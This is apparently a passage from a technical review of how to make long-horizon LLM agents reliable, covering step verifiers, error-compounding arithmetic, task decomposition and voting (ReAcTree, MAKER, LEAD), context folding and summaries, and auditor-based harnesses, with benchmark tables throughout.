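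The models looked better when they only had to detect whether a run contained a mistake, but much of this came from how many of the test runs were faulty. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty runs that are caught, was 69.9% on software engineering and 88.2% on terminal tasks. Flagging every run would have scored about 68% and 86%, because half of the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs contained a mistake. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

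### A small model trained to judge runs

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation for each step's human label in 2,416 runs. They first trained Scout to imitate the explanations from 1,904 of these runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when its labels matched the human ones.

The reward had to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Let C be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and I the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Averaging the two would give half marks to a verifier that called every step correct and found nothing. For runs with a mistake, the step score was therefore the product,

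R = C × I,

which is zero for a verifier that gives every step the same label. The full reward was 0.7 times the step score, plus 0.3 if Scout judged correctly whether the run contained a mistake.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger frontier models on runs it had not seen, including runs on biology tasks, a subject absent from its training. This suggests that the frontier models' poor results are at least partly due to their training, since a smaller model learned to do better from about two thousand labelled runs.

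### Choosing a good run and repairing a bad one

Using Scout to choose among finished runs raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight of the 89 tasks. Scout estimated the probability of success for each of five runs per task, and the harness kept the run with the highest estimate. The success rate was 84.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the selector and 80.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, which was no better than a single attempt.

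The gain was smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, though one agent in the comparison reached 76.8% in a single attempt. On the biology tasks, where Scout chose among 16 runs, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably explains part of the difference.

None of these runs recovered from a mistake because of Scout. To choose well, a verifier only has to rank a good run above a bad one, and it doesn't need to know where the bad one went wrong. If an agent solves a task with probability P and makes N independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability

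1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

With P at 60% and five attempts, this is 99%, the most a perfect selector could achieve. If the agent never solves the task, selection can't help, however good the verifier is. Selection suits the inconsistent agents that Rabanser and colleagues describe, but it takes five runs instead of one. Huang's objection about equal computation applies here too, so a fair comparison would be with one agent given five times the computation to test its own work.

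Repairing a run takes more than selecting one, because something must notice the mistake while there is still time, find where it began, work out what the agent should have done, and undo the changes that followed. Rahman and colleagues propose using a verifier to stop an agent as soon as it goes wrong, but their reported gains in task success all come from selection. In their records, when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven, and catching it did not noticeably improve their chances. A warning from outside might work better if it included a new observation, such as a failing test, and not just an opinion that something was wrong. Lee's estimate is for an approach between selection and repair, which abandons a run early and restarts it when the agent strays from the usual tools.

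Selection also needs a separate copy of the environment for every attempt. Discarding a bad run then deletes its files along with its context, so a website built in the wrong folder would disappear too. This works for code in a container, but not for an email that the agent has already sent. An auditor between the layers of a hierarchy usually judges a single worker's result after that worker has changed the environment, so rejecting the result does not undo the damage.

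## Running subtasks in separate contexts

A harness that splits a task into parts has natural places to check the work, and less to throw away when a check fails. Developers usually also run each part in a fresh context. The argument that this contains errors has four premises:

1. The task divides cleanly. A worker can finish each part with what fits in a brief, and finishing the parts finishes the task.
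2. A fresh context removes the harmful state. Whatever would have caused later mistakes was in the old text, and neither the brief nor the environment brings it back.
3. Something notices a failed part at the boundary, before another part relies on it.
4. A worker can redo the failed part, with a fair chance of a better result and no lasting harm from the first attempt.

If all four conditions hold, a mistake ruins one part of the task rather than the whole run. But each can fail on its own. A hard debugging job may not divide into subtasks, a file saved in the wrong folder stays there after the context ends, and if a worker reports success on a broken part, nothing prompts the harness to redo it.

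### Why division alone changes nothing

As calculated earlier, an agent with a 2% error rate per step completes a task of 50 necessary steps about 36% of the time. If the harness cuts the task into five parts of ten steps, each part succeeds 82% of the time, but the chance that all five succeed is still

(0.98¹⁰)⁵ = 0.98⁵⁰ = 36%.

As long as the error rate stays the same and one bad part spoils the result, it makes no difference where the cuts fall. (A fresh context may also lower the error rate, for instance by reducing self-conditioning, and that affects how long the parts should be.)

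Checking and redoing do change the result. Let P be the chance that one attempt at a part succeeds, and c the share of failed parts that a checker catches. If the harness allows one retry, a part comes out right with probability

P + (1 − P) × c × P.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| One run, or five parts with no checks | 36% |
| One run, perfect checker, one retry of the whole run | 60% |
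| Five parts, checker that catches half the failures, one retry each | 56% |
| Five parts, perfect checker, one retry each | 84% |

The 60% in the second row shows what dividing the task adds. Redoing the whole run takes another 50 steps each time, for an average total of 82. Redoing single parts brings the average total to at most 59, and the task can succeed even if every part fails once, as long as none fails twice.

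More retries don't make up for a weak checker. With unlimited retries, the checker that catches half the failures still gets the success rate only to 59%, because the harness never redoes the failures it misses. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the general rule. For a single check with no false alarms, the share of accepted parts that are wrong is

q = (1 − P)(1 − c) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − c)),

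which is 10% here, and the number of retries does not appear in it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion: extra retries make it less likely that the harness runs out of attempts, but only better work or better checking makes the accepted results more accurate. A second check that misses failures independently of the first would cut q to about 5% and raise the ceiling from 59% to 76%.

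### False alarms, repeated failures and side effects

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the checker never rejects good work, that a retry starts from a clean environment, and that it is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. All four assumptions are questionable for real agents.

False alarms do limited damage if the harness redoes each flagged part and keeps the second result. If the checker flags a share f of sound parts, the gain per part is P(1 − P)(c − f), so the check helps whenever it flags a larger share of failed parts than of sound ones. If it catches half the failures but also flags a fifth of the sound parts, the 56% in the table falls to 48%, which is still better than no check.

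An agent that edits flagged work in place can do more harm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a check after every step. A step succeeds with probability p, the agent repairs a share r of the errors the check catches, and it damages a share b of the correct steps the check wrongly flags. The check helps only if

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b.

When p is close to 1, nearly every step the checker checks is correct, so even rare false alarms matter. Suppose p is 98%, the checker catches half the errors, and the agent repairs 80% of those. If the checker also flags 5% of correct steps and the agent ruins one in five of those correct steps, success over 50 steps drops from 36% to 33%.

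The assumption that retries fail independently is probably the most optimistic one. Yang's figures showed that even agents that start afresh each time solve far fewer tasks over several attempts than independence would predict, and the same is likely for parts of a task. If a retry in the example succeeds only 50% of the time instead of 82%, the success rate for the five-part task with a perfect checker is 62% instead of 84%.

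A retry can also repeat an action that had already worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tool calls that report a failure after taking effect, such as a step in activating a customer's account that sends a message and then returns an error. It tests a wrapper that checks the state of the outside system before retrying. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate side effects in every setting tested, though it can't help when the state it reads is out of date. This check is more necessary when a retry runs in a fresh context, because that context doesn't include what the previous worker did.

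### ReAcTree

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, built a hierarchical agent that follows the containment argument closely. The design first appeared in November 2025 and carries out household chores in a simulator. Each *agent node* is a ReAct agent with one subgoal and its own context. Besides thinking and acting, it can expand, which means replacing its goal with a list of smaller ones and choosing how to run them. The choice creates a *control flow node* of one of three types, which Choi and colleagues took from behaviour trees, a way of structuring robot control:

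- A sequence node runs its subgoals in order and fails as soon as one fails.
- A fallback node tries its subgoals in order and succeeds as soon as one succeeds.
- A parallel node runs all of them, in practice one after another, and takes a majority vote on whether they succeeded.

One task was to put a wine and a juice on the coffee table. The top node created a subgoal for each drink under a parallel node, and fallback nodes searched one room after another. A plain ReAct agent with the same model didn't find the wine, which was in the bedroom, because it never left the kitchen.

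Two memories connect the separate contexts. *Episodic memory* stores records of subgoals from earlier tasks that succeeded, and each new node retrieves the most similar ones as worked examples. *Working memory* is a shared list of where any node has seen each movable object. The harness fills this list from the simulator's observations rather than the model's own text, so a location the model made up cannot spread to other nodes through it.

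On 100 household tasks, ReAcTree with Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 31% for ReAct with the same two memories. Without working memory, the success rates were 48% and 26%. Choi and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing tasks into isolated subgoals, but their test of the control flow nodes suggests that this division often accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. The agents below all had both memories.

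| Model | ReAct | Tree with sequence nodes only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31% | 46% | 61% |

For three of the four models, a tree that could only run subgoals in sequence beat ReAct by two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding fallback nodes accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain, and parallel nodes added almost nothing. This roughly fits the arithmetic, since only a fallback gives the agent a second chance. The match isn't exact, because a fallback in these tasks usually means looking somewhere else rather than repeating the failed part, and each version of the tree also had its own stored examples. The fourth model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gained 15 points from sequences alone, so dividing the task helped at least one model.

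The tree also benefited from sharing information between nodes. With LLaMA 3.1 70B and no working memory, the tree succeeded on 32% of tasks and ReAct on 30%. Working memory raised the tree to 58% but ReAct only to 33%. Without it, isolated nodes apparently searched again for things that other nodes had already seen. Episodic memory mattered most for small models. Without either memory, Qwen 2.5 72B did better as a tree than as a ReAct agent (31% against 13%), but the 7B version did worse (2% against 7%).

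Shorter contexts probably explain little of the improvement. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* predicts that separate contexts will have a lower peak length than a single context. In ReAcTree the peak was lower, but not by much. On 19 tasks that every compared setup solved, the longest prompt was 6,977 tokens for the tree and 8,316 for ReAct, both using LLaMA 3.1 70B. Average prompt lengths were almost the same because worked examples could fill up to 5,000 tokens of every prompt. The tree also took more steps, an average of 75 compared with 60 for ReAct.

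ReAcTree is weakest at noticing failure. A node succeeds when it reports that it is done, and nothing else checks. A parent node also cannot correct its own plan. In the published pseudocode, a node that expands gets no further turn and passes on whatever its control flow node reports, so it cannot add a subgoal it left out. Choi and colleagues concede that the system cannot revise wrongly chosen subgoals and has only a limited ability to recognise failures. Wrong or missing subgoals caused just 4 of the 39 failures they examined, but a request such as putting two drinks on a table is easy to divide. This gap would presumably matter more in tasks where the right division is hard to see in advance. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes a design that does replan, but confines changes to the affected subtask. That limits the disruption when the fault lies in one part of the plan, but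 helps less when the division itself was wrong.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divided a task as finely as possible. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

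Each call to GPT-4.1 mini made one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk, and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not move it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the harness put that position into the next prompt.

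The harness did not trust a single reply. It sampled answers to the same prompt until one had k more votes than any other. If a sampled answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers are identical, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With one error per thousand answers, a run without voting would almost never succeed. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which took over three million calls, and the run contained no errors.

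They also worked out what happens when each call makes m moves instead of one. If s is the number of steps and g the cost of generating one of them, the expected cost is roughly

g × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)).

The important term is pᵐ⁻¹, where m is the number of moves per call. An answer counts as a correct vote only if every move in it is right, and this becomes rare as m grows. With p at 99%, dividing by this term multiplies the cost by 2.7 for 100 moves per call and by about 23,000 for 1,000. The formula always favours one move per call, but it omits the savings from reading the rules less often when each call covers more moves. It also assumes that a move is just as easy when handled apart from the moves around it.

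Voting works only if replies don't repeatedly give the same wrong answer. The harness therefore discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair them. In the samples, the error rate rose to about 10% for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. These long replies were too rare to affect the average much, but discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

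Some wrong answers still agreed with each other. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong replies the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk on its peg, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer was still the most common, so it won. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that extra votes can add little when voters share errors. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, a thousand votes count for about as much as ten independent ones. If a shared cause pushes accuracy below one half, voting settles on the wrong answer.

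The puzzle meets the conditions for containment unusually well. Every prompt included the correct plan; a wrong plan would have produced a wrong result even if every step had been carried out correctly. The position of the 20 disks gives the next call everything it needs, so no necessary information is lost between contexts. A program can tell whether two answers match and can reject any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. Because the right answer to every step is known, the experimenters could also measure the error rate on a random sample before choosing k. A short program could solve the whole puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test the execution of a known plan, and they mostly leave finding plans to future work. In a small trial on multiplication, agents also voted on how to break up the problem, and they solved every five-digit case and about 95% of the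 six-digit ones.

### Steps that are too isolated

In their March 2026 paper *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé tried much the same method on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and found where it stops working. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The prompt again contained a strategy that leads to the best solution.

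Making each move in its own call generally helped here too, although GPT-5.2 did better on the larger boards when it wrote out several moves at a time and restarted from the latest position. But the errors were very unevenly spread. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong no more than about 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 2% of the time when it must lead by ten.

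After an error of this kind, isolation makes recovery impossible, because the next call receives a wrong position and no history to check it against. The missing history can also make the error more likely. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores a little context where the model seems unsure:

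1. Sample the next step several times in isolation. If all the answers agree, accept them and move on.
2. If they disagree, have the model write out eight steps in a row, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. Discard any continuation that contradicts a step already taken, and sample again.
4. Count what each continuation gives for the current step as a vote, and repeat until one answer leads by three.

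| Model and board size n | Single isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

GPT-5.2 with voting failed every time at n = 15 but almost never at n = 16, which needs more moves. The failures therefore came from a few particular positions, not from the length of the task. These positions differed between models, so a vote among different models might get past some of them. LEAD isn't always better than voting, as the Qwen3 result shows, and it uses more tokens. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting.

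Combining continuations that start from different positions mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero. The rate fell to 28% without the steps beyond the current one, and to 52% without the filter for contradictions.

A simple automatic check might have stopped some of the same errors with less computation. In the published errors, o4-mini dropped one red checker from a long row of identical ones and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one, so the boards came out the wrong length. MAKER's harness rejected positions with missing disks, and a similar count of cells would have rejected these boards. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors. For tasks where no such count exists, the text that carries an old mistake forward is often the same text a model needs to avoid or notice a new one, so a fresh context that removes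 the mistake also removes that information.

Uneven difficulty also appears outside this puzzle and in newer models. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra long chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied too sharply from one state to another for a single rate to describe.

### How large each part should be

The experiments pull in opposite directions. Short parts keep contexts clean and make retries cheap, while long ones preserve useful context and need fewer hand-offs. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the two costs into one model. An agent's error rate rises as its context fills up, and a new agent starts with a short context but loses something in the hand-off. They illustrate it with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. In a single context, its error rate starts at about 1%, reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th.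 Each hand-off lowers the chance of success by about 2%. For a ledger of 50 transactions, these numbers give:

| Transactions per agent | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|
| 50 (no division) | 6% |
| 25 | 18% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 22% |

No checks or retries are involved, so all of the improvement comes from the lower error rate in a fresh context. If the error rate rises by a with every step in the context, and each hand-off adds h to the chance of failure, the best length for a part is about √(2h / a). Here a is 0.2 percentage points and h is 2 percentage points, which gives between four and five transactions. If the error rate doesn't rise, it is better not to split the task.

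Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible, but they also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one AI model's error rate rose as its context grew and how much it lost in a hand-off. From this they predicted that agents taking five steps each would start to beat a single agent at about ten transactions. The divided system beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at about ten is untested.

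Checks introduce another trade-off. Suppose that a harness checks the work every k steps and, when the check fails, returns to the last point that passed. Frequent checks cost more, while rare ones mean redoing more steps after a failure. With a perfect checker that costs as much as v steps, and an error rate of e, Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that the expected cost of n steps is

(n / k) × (k + v) / (1 − e)ᵏ,

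and that the cheapest interval is roughly √(v / e) when errors are rare and checks are not too expensive. For the agent with a 2% error rate, a check that costs as much as one step is worth running about every seven steps.

They tested this on chains of 16 arithmetic operations with large numbers, where GPT-6 Astra made an error on about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, the interval their rule had selected in advance, it completed 99 of 100, though this took the equivalent of about 25 steps instead of 16. The check was a program that could work out the right answer by itself, and going back erased every trace of the failed steps, but few real tasks offer either such a check or a complete undo.

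A strong model may not need such small parts. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 mathematics problems, each depending on the previous answer. It got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when given the whole chain in a single call. It got all 70 chains right when it solved one problem per call, with only the needed earlier answer in the prompt and an accept-or-reject check. Both the smaller prompts and the check could have contributed to the difference. But dividing the task can help a model that can solve 16 linked problems in one call much less than it can help the models that Choi and colleagues used.

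Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied how finely a task was divided among workers while keeping everything else the same. The task was to decide how value-added tax applies to a sale between countries, which takes five linked decisions, such as which country's rules apply and whether the seller or the buyer owes the tax. Accuracy was 72% with one worker making all five decisions, 83% with two or three workers, and 77% with five. There were only 40 cases, and none of the main differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

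Dividing the task into smaller parts made the early decisions safer but the final one harder. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong in choosing the country. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last decision, where a worker had to combine the records of all the others.

No general rule has emerged for how large each subtask should be. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls this an open question and suggests that it may depend on the size of the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that finer division isn't always better, because the guidance given for a step can stop matching what the step turns out to need. For tasks with few clear boundaries, dividing the work where a reliable check exists probably makes more sense than aiming for a particular number of steps.

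Santos also tested failures at the boundaries. Forced timeouts did little harm because the harness could detect them and retry. The single worker even improved, from 72% to 88%, though it used almost three times as many tokens. Santos then replaced one worker's record with a false one in the correct format, citing a plausible but wrong rule. The false record could pass the automatic checks, so it didn't trigger a retry. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most where the work was most finely divided.

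## Passing only a summary between layers

Santos's false record caused damage because the next worker had no other information. In most hierarchical systems, the orchestrator is in much the same position after every subtask. When a worker finishes, the harness discards the worker's history and passes only its final message to the orchestrator, which doesn't see the changed files unless it looks at them.

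The summary is usually far shorter than the history it replaces. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a web research task in which four summaries reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000. Compression on this scale removes failed attempts, but it also removes useful details and passes on wrong conclusions without the evidence that would expose them.

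### What a summary leaves out

Losing the details of failed attempts is mostly a benefit. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a web research agent that rewrites its own history as it works. At each step, the model can replace the latest step, or a longer stretch, with a summary. In one run, the agent spent steps 6 to 16 on unsuccessful searches. It then replaced them with the conclusion that the approach was a dead end, and tried a different kind of search. This removed the failed queries from the context, so the model could not copy them as Gumaan's small models did, but kept a record that they had failed.

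Replacing details with a summary does harm when the summary's conclusion is wrong. A typical AgentFold summary records that the agent checked several sources and found that a candidate answer fails some of the criteria. If the agent ruled out the right answer because it misread one of those sources, the page that would correct the mistake is no longer in the context.

Ye and colleagues illustrate how an agent loses detail when it re-summarizes its whole history at every step. If each summary has a 1% chance of dropping a particular finding, a finding from step 1 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving to step 100 and less than a 1% chance of surviving to step 500. AgentFold avoids most of this loss by leaving older summaries alone unless the model merges them. A hierarchy also avoids it because each worker writes its report only once, so a finding is at risk once per layer instead of once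 per step. But the chance of losing a detail is probably well above 1% when a report keeps only about a twentieth of the text.

The website run shows how a summary can pass a wrong conclusion to the layer above. If an orchestrator had given steps 2 to 22 to a worker, the worker would have reported in good faith that it had built the site and encountered no errors.

| What the orchestrator could consult | What it would find | Does the mistake show? |
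|---|---|---|
| The worker's report | "Site built" | No |
| The worker's full log | No output after the change of directory, then many successful writes | Only to a careful reader |
| A list of the files in /app | The finished pages | No |
| `git status` in the folder with the pages | "not a git repository" | Yes |

The log contains more evidence than the report, but the worker had all of that evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion, so another reader might do no better. Zhao and colleagues' monitor read the logs of terminal runs and missed over two-thirds of those that were already lost. Running `git status` or listing the files would produce a new observation, but the file list would look like success. An inspection therefore has to test the actual requirement, that the pages belong to the repository.

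### A manager, an executor and an auditor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built a system around inspections of this kind. It works in rounds:

1. A manager reads a record of the task's progress and writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits. The manager has no access to the environment.
2. An executor carries out the contract in a fresh context, for up to 30 minutes, and writes a report. The harness discards the rest of its history.
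3. An auditor inspects the environment with tools that only read. It receives the executor's report, which can help it find the relevant files or windows, but not the executor's steps or reasoning.
4. The manager updates the record from the audit and chooses the next subtask, for up to 25 rounds.

The record lists requirements, files the agent has produced and facts about the environment, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. An executor's claim is never enough to mark an item as completed. The harness also monitors the auditor, and if the auditor changes any file it is inspecting, its report can't be used to mark an item as completed.

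The manager therefore still works from summaries, but they come from a model call that has inspected the result without reading the reasoning behind it. In the website case, an auditor that ran `git status` would have marked the subtask as incomplete, and the next executor would have been told at the start that the pages were outside the repository. But the misplaced pages would still have been in /app.

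Ma and colleagues compared the system with the same models working without it.

| Benchmark | Model | Without | With | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix desktop programs and the command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
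| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not reported |

The WeaveBench result is the strongest because both arrangements ran on Claude Code with the same model. The extra tokens probably don't explain the gain. Making two independent attempts per task and always choosing the better one would reach a success rate of only 1 − 0.482² = 77%, and real attempts at the same task are far from independent. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose even though the system used fewer tokens.

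The OSWorld results are harder to interpret. The agents without the harness could only use the graphical interface, one action at a time, while the harness could also use the command line. With Claude Opus 4.7, the harness completed eight tasks that the agent without it did not, but failed three that the agent without it completed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in four if the two were equally good.

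### How much the auditor contributes

Ma and colleagues did not test the system without the auditor. The gains could come from the audits, the fresh contexts, the written record or the extra rounds, and the results don't separate their effects. A direct test would let the executor's own report update the record and leave everything else unchanged.

One of the case studies shows the kind of error an audit can catch. In a task about Airflow, a program that schedules data processing, an executor saved a screenshot of the wrong screen under the right file name. The auditor noticed the error, which a check that the file existed would have missed. The file did not count as progress, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the correct screen.

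The written record may have helped more in other cases. One plain agent found that a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, did not respond. Although it had the full history of that failure, it went back to the box for more than 400 steps. With the harness, a short note in the record listed the failed interaction and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

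On Terminal-Bench, the harness helped most where an auditor can inspect the result. Successful runs in system administration rose from 16 to 24 out of 27. They fell from 19 to 16 out of 24 in data science and from 11 to 9 out of 12 in mathematics. These declines are small enough to be chance, but Ma and colleagues offer a plausible reason for some of them. The official tests may depend on a threshold or convention that nothing in the environment reveals. If the manager misreads the task, the auditor may confirm that the work meets the wrong criteria. The risk is greater because the same model normally plays all three roles and could misread the task the same way in each.

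An auditor also can't supply a skill that the executor lacks. On one Minesweeper task, Qwen's token use rose from 6 million to 97 million and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.59, below the pass mark of 0.8. Across the 17 game tasks, Qwen used about three times as many tokens with the harness as without it. Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer with it, and its average score still rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of rejection and repair. Audits took between 19% and 38% of all tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the manager took 2% to 8%.

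### Context folding

Context folding, a method from Sun and colleagues, limits what a worker returns but not what it receives, whereas most hierarchies limit both. An agent can open a branch for a subtask, and the worker in that branch starts with the whole main thread in its context, including any mistakes. When the worker finishes, it returns only a short message to the main thread, so the main agent doesn't see anything the worker leaves out.

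The tests used Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent with full history could hold 327,000 tokens in its context, while the others could hold 32,000 at a time.

| Method | Research, untrained | Research, trained | Programming, untrained | Programming, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
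| Summary whenever the context fills up | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with extra rewards | – | 62.0% | – | 58.0% |

Without training, both ways of shortening the history lowered the model's score by 6 to 9 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, folding scored about the same as full history. It scored higher only when Sun and colleagues added penalties for doing too much work in the main thread, for straying from a branch's subtask and for failed tool calls. Compared with the full-history agent, it then answered 12 more of the 150 research questions correctly and completed 3 more of the 500 programming tasks. The full-history agent was trained without those penalties, and the one for failed calls might also have helped it.

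*FoldAct* (2025) points out that a summary changes what the model will observe in later turns, which may be why training matters so much. Unlike a poor search, which wastes one step, a poor summary can mislead every step after it. Sun and colleagues' added penalties don't depend on whether a branch's message is true, so a false message lowers the reward only if the agent then fails the whole task.

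AgentFold also depended on training, because Ye and colleagues found that even the most advanced models could not reliably produce its summaries from instructions alone. After 100 steps, its context held about 7,000 tokens, 92% fewer than a ReAct agent's. AgentFold has 30 billion parameters and answered 36.2% of the questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion, answered 30.0%. Ye and colleagues did not report results for the same model trained to keep its full history, so the score doesn't show how much folding helped.

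### Hiding old tool outputs

A harness can also save space without summarizing. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared summarizing with *observation masking*, which replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in a typical step of their coding agent, so masking them removes most of the text. Both methods left the last ten steps intact. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

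| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs hidden | Older steps summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Masking outputs worked about as well as summarizing them, and in four of the five set-ups each method cut the cost by roughly 40% to 57%. For Qwen3-Coder, the cost per task fell from $1.29 to $0.61 with masking and $0.64 with summaries. The solve rate changed significantly only in the last row, where both methods did worse than keeping everything, and summaries did worse than masking. Masking may have done better than summaries because it leaves the commands in place. An agent that can see which file it opened at step 4 can open it again, while a summary may not mention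 the file.

The experiment tested single agents, so it doesn't show what an orchestrator needs from a worker, but it weakens the assumption that a written summary is more useful than a list of the actions taken. Neither method protects well against false beliefs. From step 13 of the website run onwards, masking would have hidden the empty output of step 2 but kept the command and any thought that assumed the command had worked. Fu and colleagues' system, which drops thoughts and keeps observations, would at least have preserved the evidence.

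### When planner and actor see different things

A summary can also fail because the two layers disagree about the situation it describes. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out, with both seeing the same observation. At each hand-off, the planner and actor filled in the same short form about the state of the game without seeing each other's answers, and a program compared the forms.

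In one game of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, the actor misjudged a box's position, placing it one column too far right. It pushed the box right twice instead of right and then up, and the box got stuck. The planner had read the board correctly, and its subgoal was sound.

The planner and actor disagreed at least once in 85% of the failed runs, but this alone does little to show what caused the failures. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles, the two disagreed at 41.6% of hand-offs. At that rate, if hand-offs were independent, 88% of runs with four hand-offs would contain at least one disagreement, whether or not they succeeded.

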